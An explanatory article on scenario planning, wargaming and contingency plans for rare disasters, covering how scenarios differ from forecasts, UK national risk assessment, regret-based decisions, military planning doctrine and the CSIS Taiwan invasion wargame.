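# Scenario planning and wargaming for unlikely catastrophes, and how scenarios get mistaken for forecasts

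## Scenarios, wargames, contingency plans and forecasts

Scenario planning and wargaming are methods of preparing for events that nobody can predict with confidence. In scenario planning, people describe several possible futures and ask how their plans would fare in each. In a wargame, players take opposing sides in an imagined conflict or crisis, make decisions, and deal with the consequences. Armies have used wargames for about two centuries. Oil companies, health ministries and emergency services have since adopted one method or the other, and more recently people who worry about catastrophic failures of artificial intelligence have done the same.

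Many of these exercises concern disasters that will probably never happen. They can still be useful, just as a fire drill is useful without a fire. But when people hear that officials have rehearsed a pandemic or a blockade, they often mistakenly conclude that the officials expect one.

### The basic terms

Suppose a large country might one day blockade a neighbouring island. The island's planners could produce any of the following, and each would help answer a different question.

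| Term | What it is | The question, for a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A described course of events to think or plan with; by itself it carries no claim about how likely it is | What might a blockade look like, week by week? |
| Forecast | A claim about what will happen, properly with a probability and a date, that someone can later score | How likely is a blockade before the end of 2030? |
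| Wargame | An exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and face the consequences | Once the blockade is in place, what might each side do, and where might that lead? |
| Tabletop exercise | A discussion-based game in which officials talk through their response to a scenario | Which ministry does what, and which jobs has nobody taken? |
| Contingency plan | A plan for an event that may not occur, with named actions, owners and triggers | What do we do, who does it, and on what signal? |

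Only the forecast estimates the probability of a blockade, so only the forecast can be scored against what happens. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the blockade a 5 per cent chance scores 0.0025 if it never happens and 0.9025 if it does.

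The scholarly literature mostly agrees that scenarios are not forecasts. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 definitions and counted the words in them. "Future" was the most common word, "possible" and "plausible" were both near the top, and neither "probable" nor "likely" was among the 26 most common. They also found that scenarios normally come in sets of meaningfully different alternatives, and a planner who writes four incompatible futures cannot be predicting that all four will happen. The count is skewed, though, because most of the definitions came from one school of scenario planning, which values plausibility as its measure of rigour.

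Plausible and probable are easy to confuse. A story is plausible if a reader can see how each step could lead to the next. It is probable if it matches a large share of the ways things could go. Many stories can be plausible at once.

### What a game about a blockade leaves open

Say the island's defence ministry runs a wargame that opens with the blockade already in force. The blockade is then the game's starting condition, the event that the designers take as having happened before anyone makes a move. The players decide whether to run convoys, negotiate or open fire. Suppose that, after many plays, the ministry judges that a blockade would lead to open war 60 per cent of the time. This is a conditional claim, one of the form "if A happens, B follows", and it leaves the chance of A entirely open. To get from it to the chance of war, somebody has to supply the missing number:

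P(outcome) = P(start) × P(outcome given start)

The formula holds for an outcome that can only follow from that starting event. If war could also break out without a blockade, the sum needs a second term for the other routes.

Now take two analysts who both accept the 60 per cent. One thinks that the chance of a blockade in the next ten years is 1 per cent, and so puts the chance of war by this route at 0.6 per cent. The other thinks it is 30 per cent, and gets 18 per cent. They differ by a factor of thirty, yet they could have sat at the same table, watched the same game and agreed about every move. Replaying it would not bring them any closer, because the blockade occurs in every run by design. (Whether the 60 per cent itself deserves belief is a separate and difficult matter.)

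A designer could start the game earlier, for example at a dispute over shipping inspections, and let the players decide whether to blockade. The ministry might then learn something about what would push the neighbour into a blockade or deter it. But the dispute would now be the starting condition, and the game would provide no evidence of how likely it was.

The conditional answer is enough for much of what a ministry needs. To work out how many weeks of fuel the island should hold, it has to ask what would happen if there were a blockade. Some governments use a "reasonable worst case" in the same way, sizing their preparations to a severe but plausible version of a risk.

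### Risks without a track record

For ordinary risks, P(start) comes from counting past events. An insurer sees thousands of house fires a year and can use them to price the risk of another. Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, recalled in Wack (1985), *Scenarios*, that its managers were used to betting millions of dollars on wells that might be dry. For those bets they relied on geological theory, comparisons with similar rock structures and familiar ways to spread the risk. They had none of these for an upheaval in the whole oil market, and the first scenarios he showed them gave them no basis for judgement.

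When planners call a risk "low-probability", they usually mean that it has few or no past cases, and so no usable frequency. They seldom mean that anyone has measured a small probability. An empty record is consistent with a wide range of probabilities. If an event has the same independent chance *p* each year, the chance of eighty years without it is (1 − *p*)^80, which stays above 5 per cent for any *p* up to about 3.7 per cent a year, or roughly 31 per cent over a decade. Eighty years without the event are also consistent with a *p* of 0.01 per cent a year, or about 0.1 per cent over a decade. The assumption of a constant chance is also doubtful wherever weapons, technology or governments have changed during those years.

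### Staff games and their descendants

The modern wargame began in the Prussian army of the early nineteenth century, where officers played *Kriegsspiel* over maps, with pieces for the troops and an umpire to apply the rules. Other armies' staffs adopted it. Later in the century, some officers dropped most of the rules and let an experienced umpire decide what happened. *What Strategic Wargaming Can Teach Us* (Sabin, 2021) describes this split between rules and judgement as still the most basic one in the field.

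The most widely used definition of a wargame comes from the American designer Peter Perla. In his 2016 wording, which *Forging Wargamers* (Bae, 2022) gives, a wargame is a "dynamic representation of conflict or competition". It takes place in an artificial setting, and the players have to deal with the results of their own choices. Sabin adds two tests. The players must represent groups with conflicting aims, and someone or something must determine the results of their moves (wargamers call this adjudication), so that each round starts from the results of the last. Many tabletop exercises fail both tests, because the officials all play themselves and the organisers have written the events beforehand.

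The main forms differ chiefly in who or what adjudicates:

- In a **seminar game**, the players talk through their moves and a controller judges the results. Sabin says that "talking wargames", the broader group to which it belongs, are the commonest form in governments and armed forces, because nobody has to learn any rules.
- In a **matrix game**, a player announces an action and gives reasons why it should succeed, the others argue against it, and an umpire weighs the arguments, often with a roll of the dice.
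- In a **rigid-rule game**, the designers lay everything down beforehand, as in chess, and the players need no umpire. From 1942 the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit used known speeds, turning circles and weapons to work out how escorts should protect convoys from U-boats.
- In a **computer-assisted game**, software keeps track of the forces and calculates some or all of the results. That makes repetition cheap, but a model of a real war is slow and expensive to build.

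Practitioners disagree about where the bottom of this range lies. In *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming*, published in War on the Rocks, Ed McGrady, an experienced designer of defence games, dismisses the pure discussion game as "a meeting with a fancy name". At the other end, James Sterrett of the US Army's staff college complains in his foreword to Bae's book that many senior leaders treat computer wargames as an "electronic oracle".

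People have long hoped to get predictions from games. In the 1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, the US Air Force's research organisation, built competing versions of a "Cold War Game". According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians' version failed because they could not turn human behaviour into usable numbers for game theory. The social scientists' version, a political-military game, spread to universities and the State Department. Brewer's *Gaming* (1974), a RAND paper on games as a forecasting tool, still listed validation methods among the open questions.

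### Kahn and Wack on prediction

The present sense of "scenario" also comes from RAND. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist there, took the word from the film industry, which had switched to "screenplay". Spaniol and Rowland repeat one account that he liked the word because it emphasized making up a story more than forecasting.

Kahn set out the method in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book with Anthony Wiener, in a passage now available as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. He described a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation. Working through one forces the analyst to deal with details he could otherwise avoid and shows him where a decision would change the course of events. Scenarios can serve as artificial "case histories" where real cases are scarce, which is why they appealed to people who studied nuclear war. Kahn told critics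 who thought scenarios dangerously remote from reality that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device". He valued plausibility but warned planners against considering only the most probable situations, because history is full of sequences that would have looked absurd beforehand.

Kahn (1962), *In Defense of Thinking*, had already made a similar argument in defence of his work on thermonuclear war. He wrote that such a war might be "highly unlikely, but it is not impossible", and that it was equally wrong to assume that the worst was inevitable. He also remarked that nobody can expect experts to say "If, heaven forbid" before every sentence. That is fair among specialists, but once the speaker drops the "if", a conditional claim sounds like a forecast to anyone who missed the start of the conversation.

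Wack, who knew Kahn's work, brought the method to Shell around 1970. He argued that forecasts are often right because they work while tomorrow resembles today. Managers therefore come to trust them, but they fail when conditions change sharply, which is when a company most needs them. He proposed sorting the future into uncertainties and "predetermined elements", events that have already occurred but whose consequences have not yet arrived. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the river will flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days later.

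In September 1972 his team gave Shell's top management two families of scenarios, one in which an oil supply disruption happened in 1975 and another in which enough oil somehow kept flowing. The second family included the "three-miracles" scenario, which needed three extremely unlikely things to happen together. The planners did not believe it would happen, but wrote it to show managers how much their business-as-usual plans took for granted.

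Wack called the first family of scenarios the most likely outcome. By 1973, he wrote, the team did not know when the disruption would come or how high prices would go, but "knew it would happen". They dropped the other family and kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure Shell's regret, meaning how much worse off the company would be for having prepared too early than if it had made the best choice for the delay. So Wack was forecasting a disruption and using scenarios for its timing and for how governments would respond. He now wanted to change managers' minds, because the 1972 set had interested people but no more than a third of Shell's key decision centres had acted on it.

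Since the oil embargo of autumn 1973, accounts of Shell's scenarios have gradually dropped their qualifications. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that one of the scenarios "anticipated the tripling of oil prices". But according to Harvard Business Review (2013), scenario planning in Shell's style "has never really been about predicting the future". Wack's own account, written twelve years after the embargo, gives some support to both views.

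Kahn also mixed scenarios with forecasts. In Hudson Institute's *Danger Invites Rescue* he divided variables into the genuinely unpredictable, the relatively unpredictable and the relatively predictable, and was willing to extrapolate the last kind. *The Year 2000* contains technology forecasts definite enough for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, to evaluate them decades later. Spaniol and Rowland mention a school of scenario work, probabilistic modified trends, that builds its scenarios from probable futures. Fildes (2022), in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, complains that the literature still neglects the role of forecasting in building scenarios. A text labelled a scenario may therefore also be a forecast. *AI 2027*, a dated story about the development of AI, is labelled a scenario, but its authors also offered it as their best guess.

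## Choosing which unlikely disasters to plan for, and writing the plan

A government can describe far more disasters than it can afford to prepare for, so it has to choose among them. It usually does this by ranking risks by expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by impact. A flood with a 10 per cent annual chance of killing 50 people kills five people a year on average. So does an epidemic with a 0.01 per cent annual chance of killing 50,000. This ranking puts very different dangers on one scale, and officials can defend it to a finance ministry.

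The method needs a likelihood for every risk, though, and nobody has a good estimate for events without past cases. Governments deal with this by sorting likelihoods into broad bands. The UK's classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) scores each risk from one to five for likelihood and again for impact. According to *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 House of Lords select committee report, each extra point on either scale meant a tenfold increase in the 2019 NSRA.

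On scales like these, adding two scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent, so a risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 has the same expected harm as one that scores 3 on both. Many organisations multiply the scores instead, which gives 5 for the first risk and 9 for the second, and wrongly ranks the rare catastrophe lower.

### The enemy's most likely and most dangerous moves

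A fixed probability is of limited use to military staffs because their opponents may change their plans once they see the other side's preparations. In US practice, intelligence officers write out the courses of action open to the enemy, and the staff then test their own plan against at least the most likely and the most dangerous.

In the earlier island example, the most likely hostile move might be coastguard vessels stopping and searching merchant ships, and the most dangerous might be a full blockade with missile strikes on the ports. A commander would typically plan around the searches but keep enough ships and fuel in reserve to survive the missile strikes.

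Planning for the enemy's most likely and most dangerous options takes very little time, because the staff only have to rank the options. It also stops them from planning only for the war they expect. But the most likely of six options may still have only a 30 per cent chance, and the method doesn't set a probability below which the staff can drop the most dangerous one. A plan that copes with both extremes may also fail against something in between, such as a blockade that lets food through but stops fuel.

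### The reasonable worst case

British civil planners write one scenario for each risk, the reasonable worst case. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week event in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

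The main argument for writing scenarios to a common standard is that it makes risks comparable. If the health ministry submitted the worst case it could imagine and the transport ministry submitted a routine disruption, the ranking would mostly reflect how pessimistic each ministry was. A written scenario also helps planners decide how much to prepare, such as how many hospital beds or days of bottled water to provide. The Lords committee described the choice of scenario as a subjective judgement and the result as a planning tool, but the public has often read it as a prediction.

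Planners deliberately leave out the most extreme versions of a disaster, but for some risks those versions account for most of the expected harm. Suppose a new pandemic, if it came, would have a 90 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people, a 9 per cent chance of killing 100,000 and a 1 per cent chance of killing 10 million. The expected toll is 118,000 deaths, and 100,000 of those come from the last case, which a planner might leave out as unreasonably extreme.

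### What the UK assessment leaves out

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) claims that the NSRA excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The official documents support part of this claim.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 appears in an undated extract from the NSRA's method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. To enter the assessment, a risk needed a credible possibility of occurring within two years, which "in general" meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For attacks, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the capability and that the UK was vulnerable, so a terrorist plot could qualify without a numerical probability. Risks that fell short went onto a list for later review.

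(The same document gives 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001 per cent. The correct figure is 0.001 per cent. An official who worked from the percentage would have set the bar a hundred times lower, at 1 in 10 million.)

The time limit has changed more than once:

| Document | How far ahead planners look | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 public register | Five years | "Highly implausible scenarios" |
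| 2019 NSRA | Two years | Risks judged too unlikely within that time |
| NSRA method, undated extract | Two years | In general, anything below 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 2026 public register | Five years for accidents and natural hazards, two for malicious acts | "Highly unlikely extremes" of each risk |

The 2015 wording comes from the UK government's *National risk register of civil emergencies*. By the July 2026 register, the two-year window applied only to malicious risks, which officials think can change quickly. Mengesha and colleagues' claim is therefore right about the older method but too sweeping for the current one. The 2026 guide states no minimum likelihood either. Its lowest band covers everything under 0.2 per cent, so a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.005 per cent over five years, would get the same score as one nearly forty times more likely.

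A minimum likelihood can conflict with ranking by expected harm. An event with a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of killing 10 million people would kill 50 people a year on average, ten times as many as the flood at the start of this section, yet it falls below the minimum. Under the older method, officials could also set a risk aside because they lacked the evidence to assess it, which will often be true of a new risk, however likely it is. Sam Hilton, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed twelve civil servants, told the Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the assessment did too little to explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

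In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the astronomer Lord Rees argued that estimates of likelihood over two years are a poor guide to threats that may grow every year, such as engineered pandemics, and that the country should perhaps plan twenty years ahead. The 2026 register covers slow-building dangers, including climate change and the effects of artificial intelligence, in a separate analysis of "chronic" risks.

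Officials have reason to limit the number of disasters in the register. The 2026 edition already has 95 entries, and someone has to write, check and update each one. A list of every conceivable disaster would not help a fire chief. The government also prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as power loss or mass casualties, so some of that preparation would be useful in a disaster that isn't listed.

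Combinations of disasters are another gap. The NSRA method scored single events and only noted which risks might occur together or worsen each other. The 2026 register includes eight linked scenarios, but a House of Lords committee reported in November 2026 that British plans still dealt mostly with one emergency at a time (Raj 2026, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*).

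### Planning for influenza and getting a coronavirus

Mengesha and colleagues note that influenza topped the UK's register from 2008 to 2020. The country had an influenza strategy, stockpiles and exercises, and officials believed that other governments admired its risk assessment. But the pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus. Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the committee behind the 2021 report, recalled in the House of Lords in 2023 the advice that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people, when about 211,000 had already died.

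The planners' worst case for influenza was several hundred thousand deaths, more than COVID-19 had caused by then. But they were wrong about what kind of disease it would be and what anyone could do about it. The government's 2011 influenza strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the dead. The government gave little thought to mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. In its first report, published in July 2024, the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

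Some of the preparation was still useful. Officials had drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and it became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. Hospitals drew on the influenza stockpile for masks and gloves, although it contained no gowns. Mengesha and colleagues go too far when they write that the planners' failure to anticipate transmission without symptoms made the response ineffective.

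One of the selection rules may have contributed. To keep the list short, the NSRA method discouraged including several scenarios with very similar consequences, and it allowed officials to leave out a risk if a more likely one would have much the same impact. That works when similar consequences call for a similar response. But two pandemics might fill the same number of hospital beds, and contact tracing could still be effective against only one of them, depending on how fast each spreads and when patients become infectious.

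The 2026 register has replaced influenza with "disease X", an unknown pathogen. It puts the chance of such a pandemic at between 5 and 25 per cent over five years and assumes that up to half the population falls ill. Leaving the disease unnamed makes planners freer to vary its characteristics, for example by considering one that spreads before symptoms appear and another that mostly kills children. If they settle on a single set of assumptions, they are again planning for only one disease.

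### Planning by capability, and the problem of the scenario list

Capability-based planning starts from what the government may have to do. Planners go through many scenarios, list the abilities each would demand, and invest in the abilities that recur. The US Department of Defense adopted the approach in 2001, when it had no single main enemy to prepare for. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* uses it for natural hazards, and the UK reviewed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026. Mengesha and colleagues propose it for AI crises.

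On the island, a 60-day reserve of fuel would help in a blockade, but also after a refinery fire, a tanker drivers' strike or a cyberattack on the port. The ministry can see the value of the reserve without deciding which of these is most likely. An invasion-proof bunker for the customs service would be useful in far fewer situations.

Planners still have to choose the scenarios, and their choice can shape priorities as a forecast would, without anyone noticing. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government wrote fifteen National Planning Scenarios, from which it derived the Target Capabilities List used by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Twelve concerned terrorism, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. If every scenario counts equally, an ability useful only against terrorists scores 12 out of 15 and one useful only in the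 other disasters scores 3, however often each kind of disaster actually happens.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that this skewed the list towards terrorism. The figure of twelve somewhat exaggerates the skew, because a city that can hand out antibiotics after an anthrax attack is partly prepared to hand out antivirals in a pandemic. But few of the terrorism scenarios would prompt a planner to ask how to shelter a whole flooded city for months, a problem the United States faced after Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005.

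To avoid such a tilt, Mengesha and colleagues choose a few yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and write a scenario for every combination. Three features give eight scenarios. Anyone can then see how the planners made the list and object to it. Mengesha and colleagues admit that the difficulty remains. Without explicit weights, how much each kind of danger counts depends on the mix of scenarios in the list, and explicit weights would bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid.

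### Robust decisions and regret

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out at the RAND Corporation in 2003, tests a plan against hundreds or thousands of futures instead of a short list. Analysts run the plan through a computer model under different combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it does badly, change it to cope better with those, and run it again. They want a plan that does tolerably well across most of the futures, even if another plan would do better in the expected one. They often judge a plan by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best plan for a given future. Wack's team had also measured regret at Shell.

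A small example shows how this differs from ranking by expected loss. Suppose a moderate event has a 9 per cent chance each year, a severe one has an unknown chance *q*, and the two never happen in the same year. The ministry can do nothing, buy a narrow measure for 5 that deals well with the moderate event, or buy a general measure for 10 that helps somewhat with both. The losses below include the price of the measure, and the unit could be millions of pounds.

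| | Chance | No measure | Narrow measure | General measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 0.91 − *q* | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Moderate event | 0.09 | 100 | 25 | 70 |
| Severe event | *q* | 10,000 | 10,005 | 6,010 |
| **Expected loss** | | 9 + 10,000*q* | 6.8 + 10,000*q* | 15.4 + 6,000*q* |
| **Largest regret** | | 3,990 | 3,995 | 45 |

Each expected loss is the sum of the three losses, each multiplied by its chance. The narrow measure's expected loss is always 2.2 a year lower than that of doing nothing. The general measure's expected loss is 8.6 a year higher than the narrow one's when *q* is zero, but the general measure saves about 4,000 whenever the severe event happens. It therefore has the lower expected loss once *q* exceeds about 8.6/4,000, which is 0.00215, or 1 in 465.

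Regret is the difference between a loss and the smallest loss in its row. If the severe event happens, the general measure has no regret and the narrow one has a regret of 3,995. If the moderate event happens, the general measure has a regret of 45, the difference between 70 and 25. That is its largest regret in any row, so a planner who wants to keep the largest regret as small as possible chooses the general measure.

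The planner only needs to know whether *q* is above or below 1 in 465. If one adviser estimates 1 in 50 and another 1 in 300, their estimates differ by a factor of six, but both advisers recommend the general measure. If they estimate 1 in 400 and 1 in 550, their estimates are closer but they make different recommendations, so more research would be worth paying for. Past experience would not settle the disagreement, because eighty years without the severe event are consistent with both estimates.

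Broad bands like those in the 2026 register may be enough for this decision. Anything in the lowest band has a yearly chance below roughly 1 in 2,500, which is well under the threshold, so the narrow measure is the better choice. If the severe event and the saving from the general measure were both ten times larger, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 4,650 a year. That is inside the lowest band, so the planner could no longer use the band to choose between the measures. Coarse scoring at the bottom of the scale therefore matters most for the largest disasters.

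Minimising the largest regret ignores *q*, so it would lead planners to choose the general measure even if the severe event had a one-in-a-billion chance. The answer also depends on which disasters the planner put in the table, just as capability-based planning depends on its list of scenarios. The threshold uses more of what people know, but it depends on the estimated losses. If the general measure saved 2,000 instead of 4,000 in the severe event, the threshold would roughly double, to 1 in 233.

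### Writing the plan

Once a ministry has chosen an event, someone has to write down what to do about it. The US armed forces' manual for this is Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*. Recent editions describe four levels of detail, so that a staff can put more work into some plans than others:

- Level 1 is a **commander's estimate**, which compares several possible courses of action and usually recommends one.
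- Level 2 is a **base plan**, which adds how the operation would run, the main forces and a rough timetable.
- Level 3 is a **concept plan**, an abbreviated operation plan with some of the supporting annexes. The staff would have to expand or alter it before using it.
- Level 4 is an **operation plan**, with all the annexes and a detailed schedule for moving people and equipment.

Planners can take an unlikely event seriously without devoting many resources to it by preparing a less detailed plan. The island's ministry might keep a full operation plan for interference with shipping but only a commander's estimate for an attack on its undersea cables. If the threat to the cables grew, the staff could build on that estimate.

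A plan for an event that has not happened has to take some things for granted. In the doctrine, an assumption is something planners treat as true without proof because they cannot continue planning otherwise. It should be logical and realistic, and planners should not assume away an enemy's abilities. They write down each assumption so that someone can check it, and they replace it with facts as a crisis develops. The island's plan might assume that an ally will open its airports within three days. If the ally refuses, everyone should know which parts of the plan no longer work.

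A **branch** is an option for that kind of change, such as moving supplies through a different country if the ally's airports stay shut. A **sequel** is a plan for what to do after the current operation, depending on how it ends. If the blockade ends through negotiation, the sequel might be to refill the fuel tanks before the neighbour changes its mind. If it ends in fighting, the sequel might be to evacuate the port.

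**Decision points** mark when a commander expects to have to make a key choice, and planners find them by working backwards. If rationing takes ten days to organise and hospitals and power stations must always have twenty days of fuel in hand, the minister has to decide on rationing while at least thirty days of fuel remain. A plan that merely provides for rationing "if necessary" will probably start it too late. The **trigger** is the observable event that prompts the decision, such as the stock reaching 35 days or a neighbouring navy turning back two tankers in one week. Someone must be responsible for watching for it.

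Triggers also save money, because a ministry can pay for part of a measure now and put off the rest until it sees a warning. They don't help when the warning comes too late. In the Lords committee's 2021 report, the example is a severe solar storm, which the UK would observe only about twelve hours before impact. It would learn how badly it would be hit only 15 to 30 minutes before impact, so whatever the electricity grid needed would have to be in place already. Capability-based planning does not settle when measures need to be in place, and Mengesha and colleagues say this about their own version.

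Readers can't tell from a disaster plan how likely it is to be used. In 2011, officers at US Strategic Command wrote a plan for fighting zombies, with assumptions, phases and the proper headings, to train junior planners. They said they chose an impossible enemy so that the public would not mistake a training example for a real plan.

### Treating one per cent as a certainty

Assuming that an event has happened is harmless in a written plan but becomes harmful when leaders carry the assumption into their decisions. The best-known case is Vice President Dick Cheney's reaction, in November 2001, to reports that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reports Cheney as saying that if there was a 1 per cent chance of the scientists helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms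 of our response". Suskind argues that this principle came to guide much of the Bush administration's policy, including its approach to Iraq.

In the worked example, the severe event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, so a measure that saves 4,000 when it happens is worth about 40 a year. A planner who treated the event as certain every year would pay up to 4,000 a year for the measure, a hundred times what it is worth.

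A large government can find dozens of threats with a 1 per cent chance, and it cannot respond to all of them as certainties. Drastic responses are also risky as well as expensive. If an invasion has a 1 per cent chance of starting a wider war, the doctrine requires the government to treat that war as a certainty too, which gives it reasons both to invade and to hold back. Cass Sunstein has made a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against grave dangers before they have proof.

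Planners who defend Cheney can point to the words "in terms of our response". He was arguing that the government could not wait for good evidence before it acted, not that the weapon existed. A 1 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion in a city is an enormous risk. If the explosion would kill 100,000 people, the expected death toll is a thousand. That risk easily justified immediately sending George Tenet, the director of the CIA, to Pakistan to demand an investigation.

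The defence works for investigation, which costs little and may change the estimate, but not for a war, which is expensive and irreversible. Joint doctrine offers planners a more moderate practice. They can assume the attack will happen while they write the plan, since otherwise there is nothing to plan for, and still use their estimate of its likelihood, however rough, to decide how much to spend.

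### Plans that exist mainly to reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke described nearly the opposite failure in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He called some contingency plans "fantasy documents" because their main use was to persuade people that an organisation had a danger under control. He found them where organisations had little relevant experience but needed the public or a regulator to accept something risky. The planners tend to base their confidence on more familiar events. American civil defence officials, for instance, based their plans for emptying whole cities before a nuclear war on what they knew about evacuations from storms and floods.

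One of his cases is the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. The oil industry had a long response plan for Prince William Sound, which regulators had approved. It included a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels, close to the size of the real one, but described such a spill as highly unlikely. Under the plan, equipment would reach a stricken ship in about five hours. The barge meant to carry it was out of service, and the response took more than twice that long. Nobody had shown that so much oil could be recovered from open water even with the barge ready.

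Governments are always tempted to produce plans like this. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman told the Lords committee in 2021 that any one major risk is unlikely to strike during a government's term, so governments have little incentive to prepare for it. The public may even regard the preparation as waste. But writing a plan costs much less than buying equipment, and it gives a minister something to show. The committee also found that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated emergency planning, had no power to formally audit departments' preparations, so a department could have a poor plan for years without anyone finding out.

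Planners reply that Clarke judges the document and overlooks the work of making it. President Eisenhower said in 1957 that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything", because an emergency never happens the way people expect. During planning, officials learn who controls the generators and which laws they would need, and they meet the people they would have to call in an emergency. For example, the emergency legislation that Britain had drafted for influenza remained useful even though the overall plan failed. A plan can also reassure people truthfully if the preparations behind it are real.

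This is a fair reply, but it applies only to the people who took part. A consultant can write a plan without the fire service, the hospital or the electricity company learning anything. Even a sincere plan may depend on a telephone number that no longer works, or on ambulances that three agencies each intend to use. Clarke's criticism is hardest to answer when nobody has tried to carry out the plan.

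An auditor can check for this by asking whether the barge floats and whether its crew has ever laid a boom in bad weather. In November 2026 the House of Lords committee on national resilience called British planning "out of date, underfunded and untested", according to The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026). Raj reports that the committee wanted a legal duty on public bodies and important companies to run regular stress tests. They could compare their performance in a common emergency, such as a flood, with past events, but to test themselves for an emergency that has never happened, they would have to invent one and see what people do.

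## Designing and running a game about an event that has never happened

Designing a game about an invented emergency involves a series of choices, most of which affect what the game can teach. Designers usually start by stating a question, then fix the starting condition, write the roles, prepare news to release during play, and decide how to adjudicate. They then run the game, debrief the players and, if money allows, change an assumption and run it again.

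Few teams publish enough for outsiders to check these choices. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) did in *The First Battle of the Next War*, which describes a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. They ran the game 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### The question

The CSIS team asked whether an invasion would succeed, which variables most affected the result, and what each side would lose. To answer these questions, it needed counts of ships and missiles and had to run the game many times. If it had wanted to know whether a president's advisers could agree on a response within a day, it would have needed people close to the real advisers, but might have needed only one afternoon.

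A narrow question lets designers leave things out. The CSIS team ignored cyberattacks on the American homeland and took no position on whether defending Taiwan would be worthwhile. But players rarely stay inside the limits. In *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, Dougherty complains that people who are supposed to command a campaign spend hours on grand strategy and then turn to tactical detail. He thinks designers should note when this happens, because real commanders might struggle against the same limits.

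### Starting after the disaster has begun

The CSIS game starts from the premise that China has already decided to invade. Cancian and colleagues describe this premise as a way to set up their question, not a prediction. To save time, they worked out in advance the results of China's opening missile strike on Taiwan and used them in every run.

Most games about rare disasters start late in the crisis for similar reasons. If this scenario had opened a year earlier, the Chinese team might have decided not to invade. The players would then have spent their day on diplomacy, and nobody would have learned whether Taiwan could hold a beach. A late start also avoids an argument about how likely the war is, so senior players, who can seldom give more than a day, can spend all of it on the response.

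As with the island blockade, a game that starts after the disaster has begun doesn't teach anyone how likely the disaster is or how to prevent it. RAND's "Day After" exercises partly make up for this by sending players back to the decisions that came before the crisis. A late start can also make an assumption look like a result. The summary of the CSIS report states that the invasion "always starts the same way", with a bombardment that destroys most of Taiwan's navy and air force, but the designers chose that opening beforehand.

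Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, argues that the usual starting conditions distort the politics as well. Designers typically add a sudden crisis over Taiwan to the present-day world and begin the war. Whatever has kept the peace so far, such as trade or nuclear weapons, is still in place, so players find the war unconvincing and base their decisions about escalation or helping an ally on peacetime motives. Heath would base the scenario on past wars between great powers, which usually followed years of hostility and drew in many countries.

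His method would make the politics more coherent, but it relies on past wars as a guide to a new one, and he admits they are an imperfect guide. He also accepts that peacetime assumptions do little harm in a purely military game. But his objection matters even for a game about ships and missiles such as CSIS's, because its results depended heavily on two political decisions: whether the United States would fight, and whether Japan would let it use its bases there.

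### Players, information and surprises

Designers next decide which choices the players will make. In the CSIS game, players commanded the opposing forces, but the team fixed Japan's decision about whether to join the war before each run. In the base case, Japan allowed the United States to use its bases from the start and fought only if China attacked Japanese territory, including those bases. Letting experts debate the decision or rolling a die would have been more lifelike, but the team would have lost control over which cases it examined.

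Designers also choose who plays. People who helped to design a game know its rules and can finish a run quickly, but they tend to settle on a few favourite strategies. Outsiders try new ones, most of which fail. CSIS used both, and gave each team a staff member to turn the outsiders' intentions into legal moves. Several outsiders with experience in the Pacific pointed out that the US Navy always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea, so the designers added them to the game.

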